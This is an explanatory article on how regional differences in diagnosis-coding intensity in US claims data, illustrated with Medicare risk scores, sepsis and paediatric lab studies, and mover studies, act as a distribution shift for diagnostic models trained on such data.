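# Regional differences in medical coding intensity as a distribution shift for diagnostic AI trained on claims data

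## Claims, diagnosis codes and the models trained on them

When an American doctor or hospital treats an insured patient, the insurer receives a claim, a bill that lists the services and gives diagnosis codes to justify them. Claims cover visits, tests, prescriptions and hospital stays for tens of millions of people in standard formats, which makes them attractive training data for medical AI. Models trained on past claims estimate who has a disease not yet recorded, or who will receive a diagnosis in the next year or two.

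People write diagnosis codes largely to get care paid for, and their coding habits differ. Two equally sick people can have records of very different length because they live in different regions, use different hospitals or belong to different insurance plans. *Coding intensity* is the number of diagnoses recorded for people of the same true health. A model trained on claims uses codes both as inputs and as the labels it learns to predict, so a change in coding intensity can change what its scores mean even when patients are no sicker or healthier.

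### From a symptom to a claim

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has heart failure and gets short of breath on the stairs. For her condition to appear on a claim, she first has to see a doctor and mention the breathlessness. The doctor has to suspect a heart problem, order a test such as an ultrasound scan, conclude from the result that she has heart failure, and record the diagnosis in the note. A coder then turns the diagnosis into a code, or the doctor picks one from a menu. The billing office sends the code to the insurer with the charges for the visit and the scan. If any of these steps fails, her claims history won't show that she has heart failure.

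*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traced this path for hospital stays. It treated the disease as the true variable and the code as the observed one, with error entering at each step between them. Some error arises between patient and doctor. For example, no blood test or scan could at the time confirm a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain, and doctors judging the same cases agreed on the diagnosis only 57% of the time. More error arises in the written record. One doctor writes "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another writes "cerebrovascular accident" for the same stroke, and the coder assigns two different codes, though both terms are technically correct.

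O'Malley and colleagues reviewed studies from the 1990s that reported code error rates from 0 to 70%, and they attributed this range largely to differences in method. Those figures come from an older version of the coding system and are a poor guide to current accuracy. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a more recent study of four public emergency departments in Tasmania, found that 66.8% of codes were accurate and only 4.3% were incorrect, while the rest fell in between. The raters agreed with one another about accuracy in 69.3% of cases, so their judgments were a somewhat unreliable measure.

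The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases, which began in 1893 as a French physician's list of 179 causes of death. American providers now use ICD-10-CM, a clinical version of the tenth revision. *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, from the medical publisher Unbound Medicine, gives a total of 74,879 codes as of October 2026. Each code has three to seven characters. For example, I50.9 is heart failure without further detail, and R06.02 is shortness of breath.

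The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) publish the rules for choosing diagnosis codes, and federal law requires coders to follow them. The rules treat uncertain diagnoses differently for office visits and hospital stays. Suppose a doctor sees a woman with shortness of breath and writes "probable heart failure". For an office visit, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) require the coder to record the shortness of breath, not heart failure. If she is admitted to hospital instead and her notes still say "probable heart failure" at discharge, the coder records heart failure as if the doctor had established it. An area whose doctors admit such patients more readily will therefore produce more heart-failure codes, even if its patients are no sicker and everyone follows the rules.

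The guidelines also limit which conditions belong on a claim. For an outpatient visit, coders record the coexisting conditions that require or affect care at that visit. A chronic disease can therefore be missing from a person's claims for a year in which nobody attended to it, so the absence of a code is weak evidence that the person does not have the disease.

### Medicare and the risk score

Much of what researchers know about American medical coding comes from Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Medicare covered about 67 million people in January 2024, according to CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024). In traditional, or fee-for-service, Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care.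 By March 2024, Medicare Advantage had 33.9 million members, half of the Medicare total.

Diagnosis codes affect payment differently for office visits and hospital stays. For an office visit under fee-for-service, the claim needs enough diagnoses to support the services on it, and additional ones don't increase the doctor's payment. For hospital stays, Medicare has paid since 1983 according to diagnosis-related groups, which bundle stays with similar expected costs. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes how software derives the group from the coder's diagnosis codes, and how a serious additional diagnosis can justify a higher tier. The common claim that private plans have a reason to code more while traditional Medicare has none is therefore a little too simple.

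In Medicare Advantage, diagnosis codes affect payment through the risk score, a prediction of a person's spending in which 1 is average. Without this adjustment, insurers would profit by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare's early models used age, sex and a few other demographic facts, and explained about 1% of the variation in individual spending. Adding the main diagnosis from hospital stays, in 2000, raised that to about 5.5%, and adding diagnoses from doctors' offices and outpatient clinics, in 2004, raised it to about 10%. The version that CMS introduced in 2024 explains between 12% and 19%, depending on the group of beneficiaries. Predictions for individuals are still imprecise, but CMS designed the model to be accurate on average across large groups.

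To build the score, CMS sorts the ICD-10-CM codes into 266 categories of related disease, of which 115 count towards payment. Only about a tenth of all codes fall into those 115. If a person's diagnoses fall into several categories from one family of diseases, such as coronary artery disease, only the most severe counts, while unrelated diseases add up. Some pairs, such as diabetes with heart failure, add an extra amount because they cost more together than the sum of the two. CMS then estimates each category's weight from fee-for-service claims, using one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending.

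*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, in a plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average person. His age, sex and diagnoses give a raw score of 1.034. (The weights KFF prints add up to 1.010; a heart-failure weight of 0.360 instead of the printed 0.336 would explain the difference.) CMS divides the raw score by 1.067 to keep the national average at 1, then takes off 5.9%, a standard deduction for heavier coding in private plans. His final score is 0.912, so the plan receives $10,943 a year for him.

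Now suppose the insurer searches the man's medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. That category adds 0.186 to his raw score, which brings his adjusted score to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911. His health is the same, and presumably so are his needs, but the added diagnosis raises the payment by nearly $2,000 a year. Private plans therefore have good reason to look for diagnoses, whether or not anyone treats them. CMS tries to exclude the diagnoses whose coding is most discretionary from the payment formula.

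### Vermont and the Dartmouth Atlas

Researchers used claims records to compare places long before anyone trained diagnostic models on them. In the late 1960s the physician John Wennberg took charge of a federal programme to bring modern medicine to northern New England. He and the biostatistician Alan Gittelsohn grouped Vermont's towns into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents mostly used, and counted the care that people in each area received. *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) reported wide variation between neighbouring communities in resources, use of care and spending, although the two had expected to find rural patients going without care.

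Tonsillectomy became the famous example. The journalist Maggie Mahar reports in *Braveheart* that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury, a similar town about ten miles away. Differences in throat disease probably don't explain so large a gap. Wennberg and Gittelsohn took the variation in care as a sign that doctors were uncertain about what worked, so local opinion could influence treatment.

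The Vermont method grew into the Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, first published in 1996, which maps Medicare care nationwide. Research on coding often uses its regions. According to the Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Research Methods* page, the team first assigned each postal code to the area whose hospitals its Medicare residents used most, which produced 3,436 hospital service areas. It then grouped these into 306 *hospital referral regions* based on where patients went for major heart and blood-vessel procedures. Each region has at least 120,000 people and at least one hospital that performs both these procedures and neurosurgery. Because the boundaries are based on where patients receive care, they often cross county and state lines.

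The Atlas found that fee-for-service spending per person was up to 2.5 times as high in some places as in others, and many readers concluded that the expensive regions were wasting money. *Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Bernstein, Reschovsky and White, 2011) argued that this conclusion went too far, because the share of the variation attributed to health depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers measure health. One study with five indicators, including blood pressure and smoking, attributed 18% of the regional variation in spending to health. Another used the same data with 14 more measures and attributed 29% to health.

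Researchers usually have to measure health with the diagnosis codes on claims, but doctors in some areas order more tests and code more conditions than doctors elsewhere. Adjusting for these codes can make a region look sicker than it is, while leaving health out makes it look more wasteful. Researchers can't tell from claims alone which error is larger. The Atlas also leaves out members of private plans that bear the financial risk of their care, whose share of Medicare beneficiaries has grown from about a quarter in 2011 to half. Private plans have tended to attract healthier people and have more members in some areas than in others, so the patients left in the fee-for-service data may be more representative of some regions than of others.

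### What a claims-trained model does

Regional differences in coding carry over into diagnostic models trained on claims. To build a model for heart failure, a developer might take everyone with continuous insurance through 2023 and 2024 and no heart-failure code in that time. The inputs for each person are age, sex, past diagnosis codes, prescriptions, the number and type of visits, and the tests doctors ordered, though claims usually leave out the results. The *label*, the outcome the model is trained to predict, is whether a heart-failure code appears in 2025. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A health system or insurer can then run the model on current members and invite those with the highest scores for a scan, or ask their doctors to look for unnoticed disease.

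Several codes usually describe the same disease, so the developer has to decide which ones to count. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a tutorial on building prediction models for hospital patients, describes other problems with using codes as labels. Coders typically assign them after discharge, for reimbursement, and the codes don't show when the doctor made the diagnosis. A code may even record a diagnosis the doctor was only considering. Emergency patients may get a code only for the complaint that brought them in, while patients on a ward also get codes for chronic diseases.

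The largest claims-trained models in routine use are probably the ones behind the Medicare risk score. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS gradually replaced its V24 model with the 2024 model, V28, and used both to help set payments during the transition. These models take the same kind of input as a diagnostic model, but they predict next year's spending rather than a diagnosis. This avoids the problem of incomplete labels, because Medicare has records of what it paid, while no complete list exists of people with heart failure.

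CMS's models also show *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. CMS reports that its models predict less accurately as they age, because prices, use of care, demographics and health status all change. It responds by re-estimating the weights on newer claims. A shift between regions works in a similar way, but a developer who moves a model may have no new labels to retrain on, or may not notice that anything has changed.

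Developers mostly check two properties to see whether a model's performance has declined. The first, *calibration*, is agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 1,000 people a 10% chance of a heart-failure code, about 100 of them should receive one. CMS runs a similar check by dividing predicted by actual spending for groups of beneficiaries. It finds that its models' predictions are somewhat too high for the people with the highest predicted costs and too low for those with the lowest.

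The other property is ranking, usually measured by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later received the code than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. A model can therefore rank patients well in a new region and still be badly wrong about how many of them are ill.

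For a model of this kind, both figures normally measure how well its scores match diagnosis codes. If no doctor has yet recorded her heart failure, the woman on the stairs counts as healthy in the test data. A model that ranks her near the top of the list is medically correct, but its measured AUROC falls.

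## What coding intensity is and how it differs from disease prevalence

The *prevalence* of a disease is the share of people who have it. Claims show only its *coded rate*, the share of people who have a diagnosis code for it. The coded rate depends partly on prevalence and partly on coding intensity.

Researchers define coding intensity in slightly different ways. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, uses the term in its yearly report *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) to mean that members of private plans have more diagnosis codes, and so higher risk scores, than the same people would have in fee-for-service Medicare. KFF applies the term to any groups of patients and adds that higher coding intensity is not necessarily fraudulent. In *Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (2017), the economists Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues use "diagnostic intensity" to mean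 providers' tendency to make and record diagnoses. All these definitions compare people of similar health and leave open why one group has more codes.

### The coded rate of a single disease

Some people with a heart-failure code have heart failure, and others don't. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick people who get the code, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people who do not get it. Adding the sick people with a code to the healthy people with a code gives the coded rate:

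coded rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity from the basic rules of probability. It holds whatever causes the errors.

Sensitivity and specificity also give an exact definition of coding intensity. For a person of given health, the expected number of codes is the sum of the sensitivities for the diseases she has, plus the sum of (1 − specificity) for the diseases she doesn't have. One region codes more intensively than another if the same person would have a higher expected number of codes there.

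Very different regions can have the same coded rate. Here are three invented ones, each with 1,000 older residents:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with heart failure | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 36% | 71% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Sick people with the code | 72 | 71 | 32 |
| Healthy people with the code | 8 | 9 | 48 |
| Coded rate | 8% | 8% | 8% |

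Heart failure is five times as common in Region A as in Region C, but 80 people in each region have the code for it in their claims. The code is also a less reliable sign of the disease in Region C, where 40% of people with the code actually have heart failure, compared with 90% in Region A.

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the identity for the prevalence:

prevalence = (coded rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

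Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. It correctly gives 4% with Region C's own sensitivity and specificity, but 20% with Region A's. Edwards and colleagues warn that the method needs accuracy figures that carry over to the population being studied, and they think the lack of such figures is perhaps the main obstacle to its use.

Claims alone can't determine prevalence, sensitivity or specificity. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) points out that the identity has these three unknowns, while the data provide only one number, the coded rate. Adding millions of patients makes that rate more precise but reveals nothing more about the unknowns. The coded rate must lie between sensitivity and (1 − specificity), which sets some limits. If 8% of people have a code, and sick people get it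 more often than healthy people, then sensitivity is at least 8% and specificity is at least 92%. These limits are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100%.

Lewis and Torgerson show that two imperfect tests, applied in two populations with different prevalences, can provide enough information to estimate both the prevalences and the tests' accuracy. However, the tests have to err independently, and each has to be equally accurate in both populations. Claims data fit these conditions poorly. A researcher might use prescriptions for heart drugs as the second test, but a doctor who misses a patient's heart failure will probably neither code it nor prescribe for it. Regional coding differences also cast doubt on the assumption of equal accuracy.

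Estimating the ratio of two prevalences is a more modest goal than estimating each one. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents a method for doing this when many cases go undiagnosed. The method assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, regardless of group. In claims data, though, symptoms are also recorded as codes, so regions may differ in how fully they record them.

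The direct way to separate coding intensity from disease prevalence is to find out who is really ill. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023) did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*. Trained doctors reviewed the charts of 10,334 stays in ten German hospitals and compared them with the billing codes. Severe sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, but only 1.4% had a code for it. The codes had a sensitivity of 34.4% and a specificity of 99.8%. Of every 1,000 stays, about 33 involved severe sepsis and about 11 of those had the code, as did about two stays without severe sepsis.

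The sensitivity of sepsis codes ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% between the hospitals. If every hospital had a true rate of 3.3% and a specificity of 99.8%, coded rates would still range from about 0.5% to 2.1%. Schwarzkopf and colleagues also found that 41.9% of patients with a code for severe sepsis died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients who had it. More severe cases were evidently more likely to be coded. Two regions with identical coding habits can therefore differ in sensitivity because one has milder cases, so a fair comparison has to match patients on severity as well as on disease.

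### Five sources of a higher coded rate

A region's coded rate can be higher because of more disease, more observation, a lower threshold for calling a finding abnormal, fuller recording of what doctors already know, or upcoding. More disease raises the prevalence term in the identity. The other four make up coding intensity and affect the coded rate by changing sensitivity and specificity.

Patients in one region may have more recorded diagnoses because they have more disease. A former mining town probably has more chronic lung disease than a nearby suburb, and its claims should show this. The extra diagnoses make the record longer without changing its accuracy. Regional gaps in recorded illness often reflect both disease and coding. Finkelstein and colleagues compared two Texas regions, McAllen and El Paso. Based on risk scores, McAllen's patients appeared 25% sicker. When the researchers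 adjusted for local diagnostic practice, which they estimated from people who moved between regions, the gap was 15%.

Coding intensity can rise because doctors test more. Suppose a man with back pain has an ultrasound scan that reveals a bulge in his aorta, the body's main artery. In a region where doctors order fewer scans, he would have the same bulge but no code. Finding it makes his record more accurate. But each extra test could also give a false alarm, so specificity may fall while sensitivity rises.

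Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, studied the claims of 5.2 million fee-for-service patients across the 306 hospital referral regions. They measured how closely doctors observed patients by the average number of doctors' visits in the last six months of life, which ranged from 10 to 59. Visit rates accounted for about half of the regional variation in recorded illness, but did not correlate with death rates adjusted for age, sex and race. This suggests that much of the extra recorded illness came from closer observation, but doesn't prove it, because many chronic diseases rarely kill and extra care might keep sicker people alive.

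Wennberg and colleagues treat the number of recorded diagnoses as the true amount of disease multiplied by the "intensity of observation". This resembles the identity without its second term, which accounts for healthy people with codes. Their concept is broader than observation intensity defined as the amount of visits, tests and scans, because it includes the thresholds at which doctors call a result abnormal.

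Coding intensity can rise because the threshold for coding a disease falls. Many tests produce a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as disease. Doctors judge kidney function partly by creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction*, Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015) followed patients with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals. Those with a code for acute kidney failure averaged a creatinine rise of 1.99 milligrams per decilitre in 2005 and 1.49 in 2013. The share of coded patients who met a fixed laboratory definition fell from 65.2% to 41.5%.

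Whether this made the records less accurate depends on what counts as kidney failure. Rhee and colleagues chose a strict definition to include only undeniable cases, so many of the other patients may have had a real but milder kidney injury. The newer codes are worse for counting severe cases but may be better for finding all cases.

Coding intensity can rise because doctors record more of the conditions they treat. A doctor may treat a patient's diabetes and kidney disease at the same visit but list only the diabetes on the claim. Adding the kidney disease raises sensitivity without lowering specificity, so the record becomes more accurate. In Boston, recording became fuller as the threshold for coding fell, and the share of patients meeting the strict definition of kidney failure who had a code for it rose from 59.3% to 87.5%. Between 2005 and 2013, kidney-failure codes in patients with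 suspected infection rose from 322 to 547 per 10,000 hospital stays, which would look like a large increase in kidney failure to someone with only the claims. Over the same period, cases that met the laboratory definition fell from 354 to 260 per 10,000.

Recording diagnoses more fully takes staff and money. *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices* found that New York hospitals with a larger share of privately insured patients coded more intensively. It attributes this to those hospitals having more resources, and more incentive, to pay for coding systems and trained staff. The official rules leave room for such differences. Under the CDC (2026) guidelines, coders leave an abnormal test result from a hospital stay off the claim unless the doctor has indicated that it matters clinically. If the doctor ordered further tests or treatment because of the result, the coder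 may ask the doctor whether to add it. A hospital with enough coders to ask will therefore record more codes than one without, even though both follow the rules.

Upcoding makes a patient look sicker in the record than she is. For example, a woman who had breast cancer years ago and needs no further treatment should have a code for a history of cancer. A code for current cancer makes her look much sicker. Upcoding lowers the record's specificity and accuracy, and an honest mistake of the same kind lowers them just as much.

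Higher coding intensity alone doesn't show whether records are good or bad. MedPAC lists both fuller documentation and fraudulent data among the reasons private plans code more, and says the available data often can't separate the causes. The distinction matters little for Medicare's budget, because extra codes raise payments either way. It matters more to someone who uses the codes as labels, because fuller documentation makes them a better guide to disease and upcoding makes them a worse one.

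### Laboratory values and codes in Toronto and Stanford

Researchers can check diagnosis codes against laboratory results. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes in the context of machine learning for healthcare* (Guo et al., 2024) compared the two at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and the children's hospital at Stanford in California, using electronic health records, which contain test results that claims usually lack. The data covered 59,298 admissions in Toronto and 24,639 at Stanford between June 2018 and August 2022, for patients aged 28 days to 17 years. The median age was six at both hospitals, and the mix of boys and girls was similar.

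The team chose seven conditions that a blood test can define. For each admission, they checked whether any result fell outside the hospital's own reference range and whether any passed fixed thresholds for a mild, moderate or severe abnormality. They also checked whether the admission had at least one diagnosis code for the condition. They then calculated odds ratios, adjusted for age group and repeated admissions. Each ratio divides the odds of a finding at Stanford by the odds in Toronto, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

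| Condition | Severe result, Toronto | Severe result, Stanford | Odds ratio | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 |
| Hyperkalaemia (high potassium) | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 |
| Hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.3 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| Hyponatraemia (low sodium) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
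| Neutropenia (few of a type of white blood cell) | 3.9% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Anaemia | 4.5% | 7.8% | 1.8 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 |
| Thrombocytopenia (few platelets) | 3.9% | 5.3% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 |

Codes were more common at Stanford for every condition. Rates based on laboratory results were much closer, with odds ratios between 0.7 and 2.9 across all four definitions. Severe neutropenia was less common at Stanford, but neutropenia codes were more than twice as common there. In Toronto, 810 admissions had a severely high potassium result and only 38 had a code for hyperkalaemia, so at most 5% of the severe cases were coded. At Stanford, the upper limit was 60%.

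Codes agreed poorly with laboratory results overall. Average specificity was 98.4%, but average sensitivity was only 20.3%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.21. Toronto had lower sensitivity and kappa than Stanford, but higher specificity. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results generally had more codes, with rank correlations from 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.36, so the number of codes in a ward was a weak indicator of how many of its patients had the condition.

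More disease at Stanford can explain only a small part of the gap in codes. More testing at Stanford may explain some of the gap in laboratory results, because Toronto ran fewer of every test per inpatient day and could have missed some abnormalities. But it can't explain why so many results already in Toronto's records had no matching code. The hospitals also used different reference ranges, notably for potassium and platelets, so the same platelet count could be normal at one and abnormal at the other. The fixed thresholds remove this difference from the laboratory rates, though perhaps not from doctors' decisions about what to diagnose.

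Recording habits are therefore the most likely main cause, and national rules may be partly responsible. CIHI's *Assigning Diagnosis Types to DAD Abstracts* (2022), a guide to Canadian hospital coding, counts a coexisting condition as significant if it needs treatment beyond maintenance, lengthens the stay by at least 24 hours or significantly affects treatment. The CDC's American guidelines also include conditions that only required evaluation, diagnostic tests or closer monitoring. Guo and colleagues mention national coding differences as a possible cause but didn't test this explanation.

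Low sensitivity here doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. A slightly low sodium level that corrects itself may not need a code under either country's rules. A code without an abnormal result doesn't prove upcoding either, since a child under treatment for a known blood disorder can have normal counts during one stay. Separating these cases would require reviewing the charts.

The study is good evidence that codes can differ far more than test results do, but it provides little evidence of how much regions differ. It compares one specialist children's hospital in each of two countries with different payment systems, and differences in the hospitals' record systems and data processing may also have affected the results. It covers conditions that a blood test can define, unlike dementia or most heart failure, and its patients are children in hospital, while most research on regional coding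 concerns older people on Medicare. The eighteenfold odds ratio for hyperkalaemia describes only these two hospitals, and others in Ontario or California might code quite differently.

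## How much recorded illness differs between US regions

Most of the evidence on regional coding comes from four studies of older people in fee-for-service Medicare. Two compared the 306 hospital referral regions in a single year, and two followed people who moved between regions. All four left out members of private plans, for whom the researchers lacked complete claims.

### Recorded illness and deaths in 2007

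Welch, Sharp and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in Diagnosis Frequency and Risk of Death Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, counted how many of nine serious chronic conditions appeared on the 2007 claims of 5,153,877 people. The conditions were cancer, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary artery disease, heart failure, peripheral artery disease, severe liver disease, diabetes with organ damage, chronic kidney failure and dementia. People averaged 0.58 recorded conditions in Grand Junction, Colorado, and 1.23 in Miami.

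Most regions were much closer together than that. The middle half had averages between 0.80 and 0.96, so a region at the top of that range recorded about 20% more illness than one at the bottom. A developer moving a model between two ordinary regions would usually face a gap of this size rather than the twofold gap between Grand Junction and Miami.

Death rates offer a way to check whether Miami's patients really have twice as much disease. As The Incidental Economist's blog post *Are you really sicker?* explains, more illness should mean more deaths, other things being equal. Individuals with more recorded conditions did die more often. Of every 1,000 people with none of the nine conditions on record, 16 died, compared with 45 of those with one, 93 of those with two and 154 of those with three. But people with the same number of recorded conditions were less likely to die in regions that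 recorded more conditions on average. Welch and colleagues sorted the regions into fifths by that average. Among people with one condition, 51 per 1,000 died in the lowest fifth and 38 per 1,000 in the highest. Among people with three, 168 per 1,000 died in the lowest fifth and 137 in the highest.

Differences in coding alone can produce this pattern. Suppose two regions each have 200 people with severe heart failure, of whom 20 die within a year, and 100 people with a mild form, of whom 3 die. Doctors in the first region code only the severe cases, so 100 per 1,000 coded patients die within a year. Doctors in the second region code both forms, so the rate is 77 per 1,000. The same number of people die in both regions, but the second appears to have more heart failure and better survival.

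Better treatment could also explain the lower death rates, but then one might expect fewer people to die overall in the regions that diagnose more. Wennberg and colleagues found almost no difference in the same year of claims. After adjustment for age, sex and race, 50.0 per 1,000 people died in the fifth of regions where dying patients saw doctors most often, which also tended to record more illness, compared with 51.0 in the fifth with the fewest visits. Sicker patients and better care could together produce this result, but their effects would have to cancel out rather exactly.

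Don McCanne, a doctor who commented on the paper for a group that campaigns for single-payer insurance, blamed upcoding. The death rates aren't enough to establish that, because they would fall in the same way if doctors found more mild disease or recorded it more fully.

### The visit correction

Wennberg and colleagues tried to remove the part of recorded illness that comes from closer observation. They measured observation by the rate of doctors' visits in the last six months of life, which correlated with recorded illness but not with deaths. The visit rate explained 53% of the variation between regions in the average risk score (R² = 0.53) and 46% in the average Charlson index (R² = 0.46), which adds up 19 conditions, weighted by how well they predict death within a year.

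The correction works as follows:

1. Calculate each person's illness score from the diagnosis codes on their 2007 claims.
2. Give each person the visit rate of their region, calculated from patients who died in 2006.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the illness score from the visit rate.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the person's actual score. The remainder is the corrected score.

Suppose the line predicts a Charlson score of 1.0 in a region with 20 visits and 1.6 in a region with 55. A person with a recorded score of 2 then has a corrected score of 1.0 in the first region and 0.4 in the second. The same codes therefore count as worse illness in the region where doctors look for illness less often.

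The standard method adjusts death rates with the uncorrected scores. It predicts more deaths in regions with more recorded illness, so a region with more recorded illness looks good if its actual death rate is average. The table shows deaths per 1,000 people under each method, using the Charlson index.

| | Visits in last six months | Adjusted for age, sex and race only | Also for recorded illness | Also for visit-corrected illness |
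|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of regions with fewest visits | 18.0 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Fifth of regions with most visits | 43.9 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Minneapolis | 20.3 | 43.4 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| Los Angeles | 55.9 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 55.0 |
| Miami | 58.3 | 51.6 | 42.2 | 52.2 |

With the standard method, death rates look 18% lower in the high-visit fifth than in the low-visit fifth, although nearly the same share of people died in each. The correction removes most of this gap but works less well for some regions. Los Angeles ends up further from its original rate with the correction than without it, and Minneapolis is still well above its original rate.

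Wennberg and colleagues support the correction mainly by showing that it makes illness scores better at explaining regional death rates. For the Charlson index, R² rose from 0.11 to 0.21. This increase follows almost automatically from their other results, so it provides little independent support. Visits accounted for 46% of the variation in the index. If visits are unrelated to deaths, subtracting the visit component removes only variation that didn't help explain deaths, and R² should rise to about 0.11 ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 0.20, close to the observed 0.21.

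The case for the correction therefore depends on the original finding that visits correlate with diagnoses but not with deaths. If some of the extra diagnoses are real diseases that rarely kill, such as arthritis, the correction removes real illness and still passes the test. The corrected scores explain less than a quarter of the regional variation in deaths.

Measuring visit rates among people who survived the year, rather than among people near death, gave similar results. The method cannot separate closer observation from upcoding, because it also removes the effect of any coding habit that goes with frequent visits.

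### People who move to another region

A comparison of regions can't rule out that their residents differ in health. Mover studies avoid much of this problem by comparing the same person's records before and after a move. If a woman's list of diagnoses grows faster after she moves to Miami than it would have after a move to Minneapolis, her health before the move can't explain the difference.

In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010) used a 20% sample of Medicare beneficiaries to find people who moved in 2001, 2002 or 2003. They sorted the hospital referral regions into fifths by how much Medicare spent on patients in the last six months of life, at standardised prices. They counted nine serious chronic conditions on each person's claims from two years before the move to three years after it. To leave out diagnoses a doctor was only considering,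 they required a code from a hospital stay or from two doctors' claims at least a week apart.

The study began with 255,264 movers and ended with 51,914. The researchers dropped 49,431 who died within three years, 89,037 who moved again, joined a private plan or lost part of their coverage, and 64,882 who got at least a tenth of their care outside their region of residence. This last group includes "snowbirds", who spend the winter somewhere warm. Adding them back gave similar results.

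Recorded diagnoses rose in every group, because people aged and doctors everywhere were testing more. They rose most among people who moved to a region with more intensive care:

| Fifth of regions before the move | Moved to a lower fifth | Moved within the same fifth | Moved to a higher fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least intensive) | – | 61.7% | 100.8% |
| 2 | 52.7% | 62.6% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 65.4% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
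| 4 | 61.8% | 68.4% | 84.3% |
| 5 (most intensive) | 42.6% | 58.5% | – |

The percentage increases look large partly because the starting numbers are small. People who moved from the lowest fifth to a higher one had an average of 0.55 conditions before the move, and a 100.8% rise brought them to about 1.10. Those who moved within the lowest fifth went from 0.59 to about 0.95. The gap between the two groups after the move was about one diagnosis for every seven people.

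Song and colleagues also estimated that each step up to a higher fifth raised the Medicare risk score by 5.9% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 6.7%), allowing for age, sex, race and the score before the move. The pattern was the same for moves within one of the nine large census regions, so a general difference between regions such as the South and the Midwest can't account for it.

### The mover regression and the regional factors

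Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, extended this idea from five groups of regions to all 306. They used claims from 1998 to 2008 and had 497,097 movers, nearly ten times as many as Song's team. Their model divides a person's recorded illness in a given year into several parts:

log of recorded illness = person + place + year + age and time since the move + chance

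The *person* term is everything about someone that stays the same wherever they live. The *place* term is what a region adds to the record of anyone who lives there. Only people who move can help separate the two, because their place term changes while their person term stays the same.

Suppose people who move from region A to region B see their scores rise by about 16%, while people who move from B to A see theirs rise by about 4%. Moving and getting older affect both groups, so the average rise of 10% doesn't depend on the direction of the move. Region B therefore adds about 6% compared with region A. The regression makes this comparison for every pair of regions at once.

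For the Medicare risk score, regions above the median scored about 12% higher on average than regions below it. The place term accounted for 51.5% of this gap, so the same person would score about 6% higher in a typical above-median region than in a typical below-median one. For three other measures of illness, including the Charlson index, the place share was 57% or 58%. The rest of each gap came from differences that people kept when they moved.

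In their 2017 article, Finkelstein and colleagues turned the place terms into an adjustment factor for each region. Multiplying a region's average risk score by its factor estimates what the score would be under average coding. Miami's score had the largest reduction, 13%, and St. Paul, Minnesota's had the largest increase, 10%. Raw scores of 1.20 in Miami and 0.95 in St. Paul would both adjust to about 1.04, indicating the same health. Moving from St. Paul to Miami would therefore raise a person's raw score by about 26% with no change in health.

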